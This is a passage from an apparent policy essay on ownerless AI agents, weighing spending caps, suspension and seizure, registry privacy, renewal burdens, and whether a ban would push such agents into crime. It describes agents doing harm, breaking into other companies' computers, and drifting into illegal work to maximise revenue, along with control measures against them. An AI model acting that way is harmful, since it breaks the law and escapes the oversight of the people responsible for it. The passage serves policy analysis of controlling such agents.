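Suppose an ownerless agent does $350 of harm a month. A spending cap would prevent $175 of that and cost a lawful owner $20, so it is worthwhile once $P$ exceeds about 10%. Suspension would prevent the other $175 but cost a lawful owner $200 in lost business, so it is worthwhile only once $P$ exceeds 53%. In the table, the cap is justified after one month's silence and suspension after two. Seizure needs stronger evidence and a judge, because a living owner may struggle to recover money that a court has paid out.

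These figures rest on the assumption that no agent replies from a dead owner's email account, so a regulator should sometimes contact owners by post or ask them for a video call.

This sequence doesn't suit agents that are doing serious damage. A host that finds an agent breaking into other companies' computers should suspend it immediately, whether or not it has a principal. A host can usually rely on its contract to suspend its own customer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that it is less clear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across many networks and interrupted other people's work.

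### Privacy and lawful software

To find Petra's agent, a regulator would want to combine hosting, payment and platform records with the register of deaths. The combined file would show what a million owners buy, publish and earn, and when they last logged in, so police, divorce lawyers and thieves would all have reasons to want it. It would do much less harm if each host checked its own customers against a list of recent deaths and shared only the matches.

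Registries can also limit what they reveal. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the public record of an agent contains no names, and the registrar identifies the person behind it only as the law provides. This protects owners from their neighbours and competitors, but not from a government that changes the law or someone who steals a copy of the registrar's files.

Anonymous speech is harder to protect because people can use agents to speak. Ball wants to keep anonymous social media accounts and suggests that a website could confirm that a user is human without learning who they are. He would not allow anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing. This compromise is sensible because a dissident who posts news through a small automated account needs little computing. But many abandoned agents also need little computing, so they could remain anonymous too.

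Renewals and identity checks also burden people whose software is meant to run unattended. If a million owners each spent five minutes a month renewing a permission, they would spend a million hours a year, or 10,000 hours for each of the 100 agents without a principal. If renewals were required only for agents that have their own wallets or run on machines their owners don't control, and there were 20,000 of those, the total would fall to 20,000 hours a year. Most backup programs and weather stations would be exempt.

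### Whether a ban would push agents into crime

Ball argues that banning agents without principals altogether could make matters worse, because agents that can't earn money lawfully would turn to crime. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened the harms of the drug trade.

The argument is strongest for capable agents that need an income and can choose how to earn it. But a ban could increase the proportion of agents that commit crimes while reducing the number of crimes. Suppose 1,000 agents have no principal and 100 of them are criminal. If a ban makes 900 run out of money and stop, and 60 of the remaining 100 are criminal, the number of criminal agents falls to 60. If only 700 stop and the same proportion of the remaining 300 are criminal, the number rises to 180. Nobody has evidence about which outcome is more likely.

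Ball's own account of the agents' economy also weakens the case for tolerating them. He expects competition to push pay for online gig work down to subsistence level, and notes that crime sometimes pays much better. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may drift into illegal work because it is more profitable. Access to lawful markets would give such an agent a reason to avoid crime only if the work paid well enough and the authorities could credibly threaten to cut off that access. To make that threat credible, the authorities must be able to identify the agent, so Ball's case against a ban relies on an identity system that doesn't yet exist.

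Agents that lose their principals by accident are different. Petra's agent can design logos and has instructions to sell them. If the freelancing site closed the agent's account, the agent would most likely send a few error messages to her mailbox and stop when the rent ran out.
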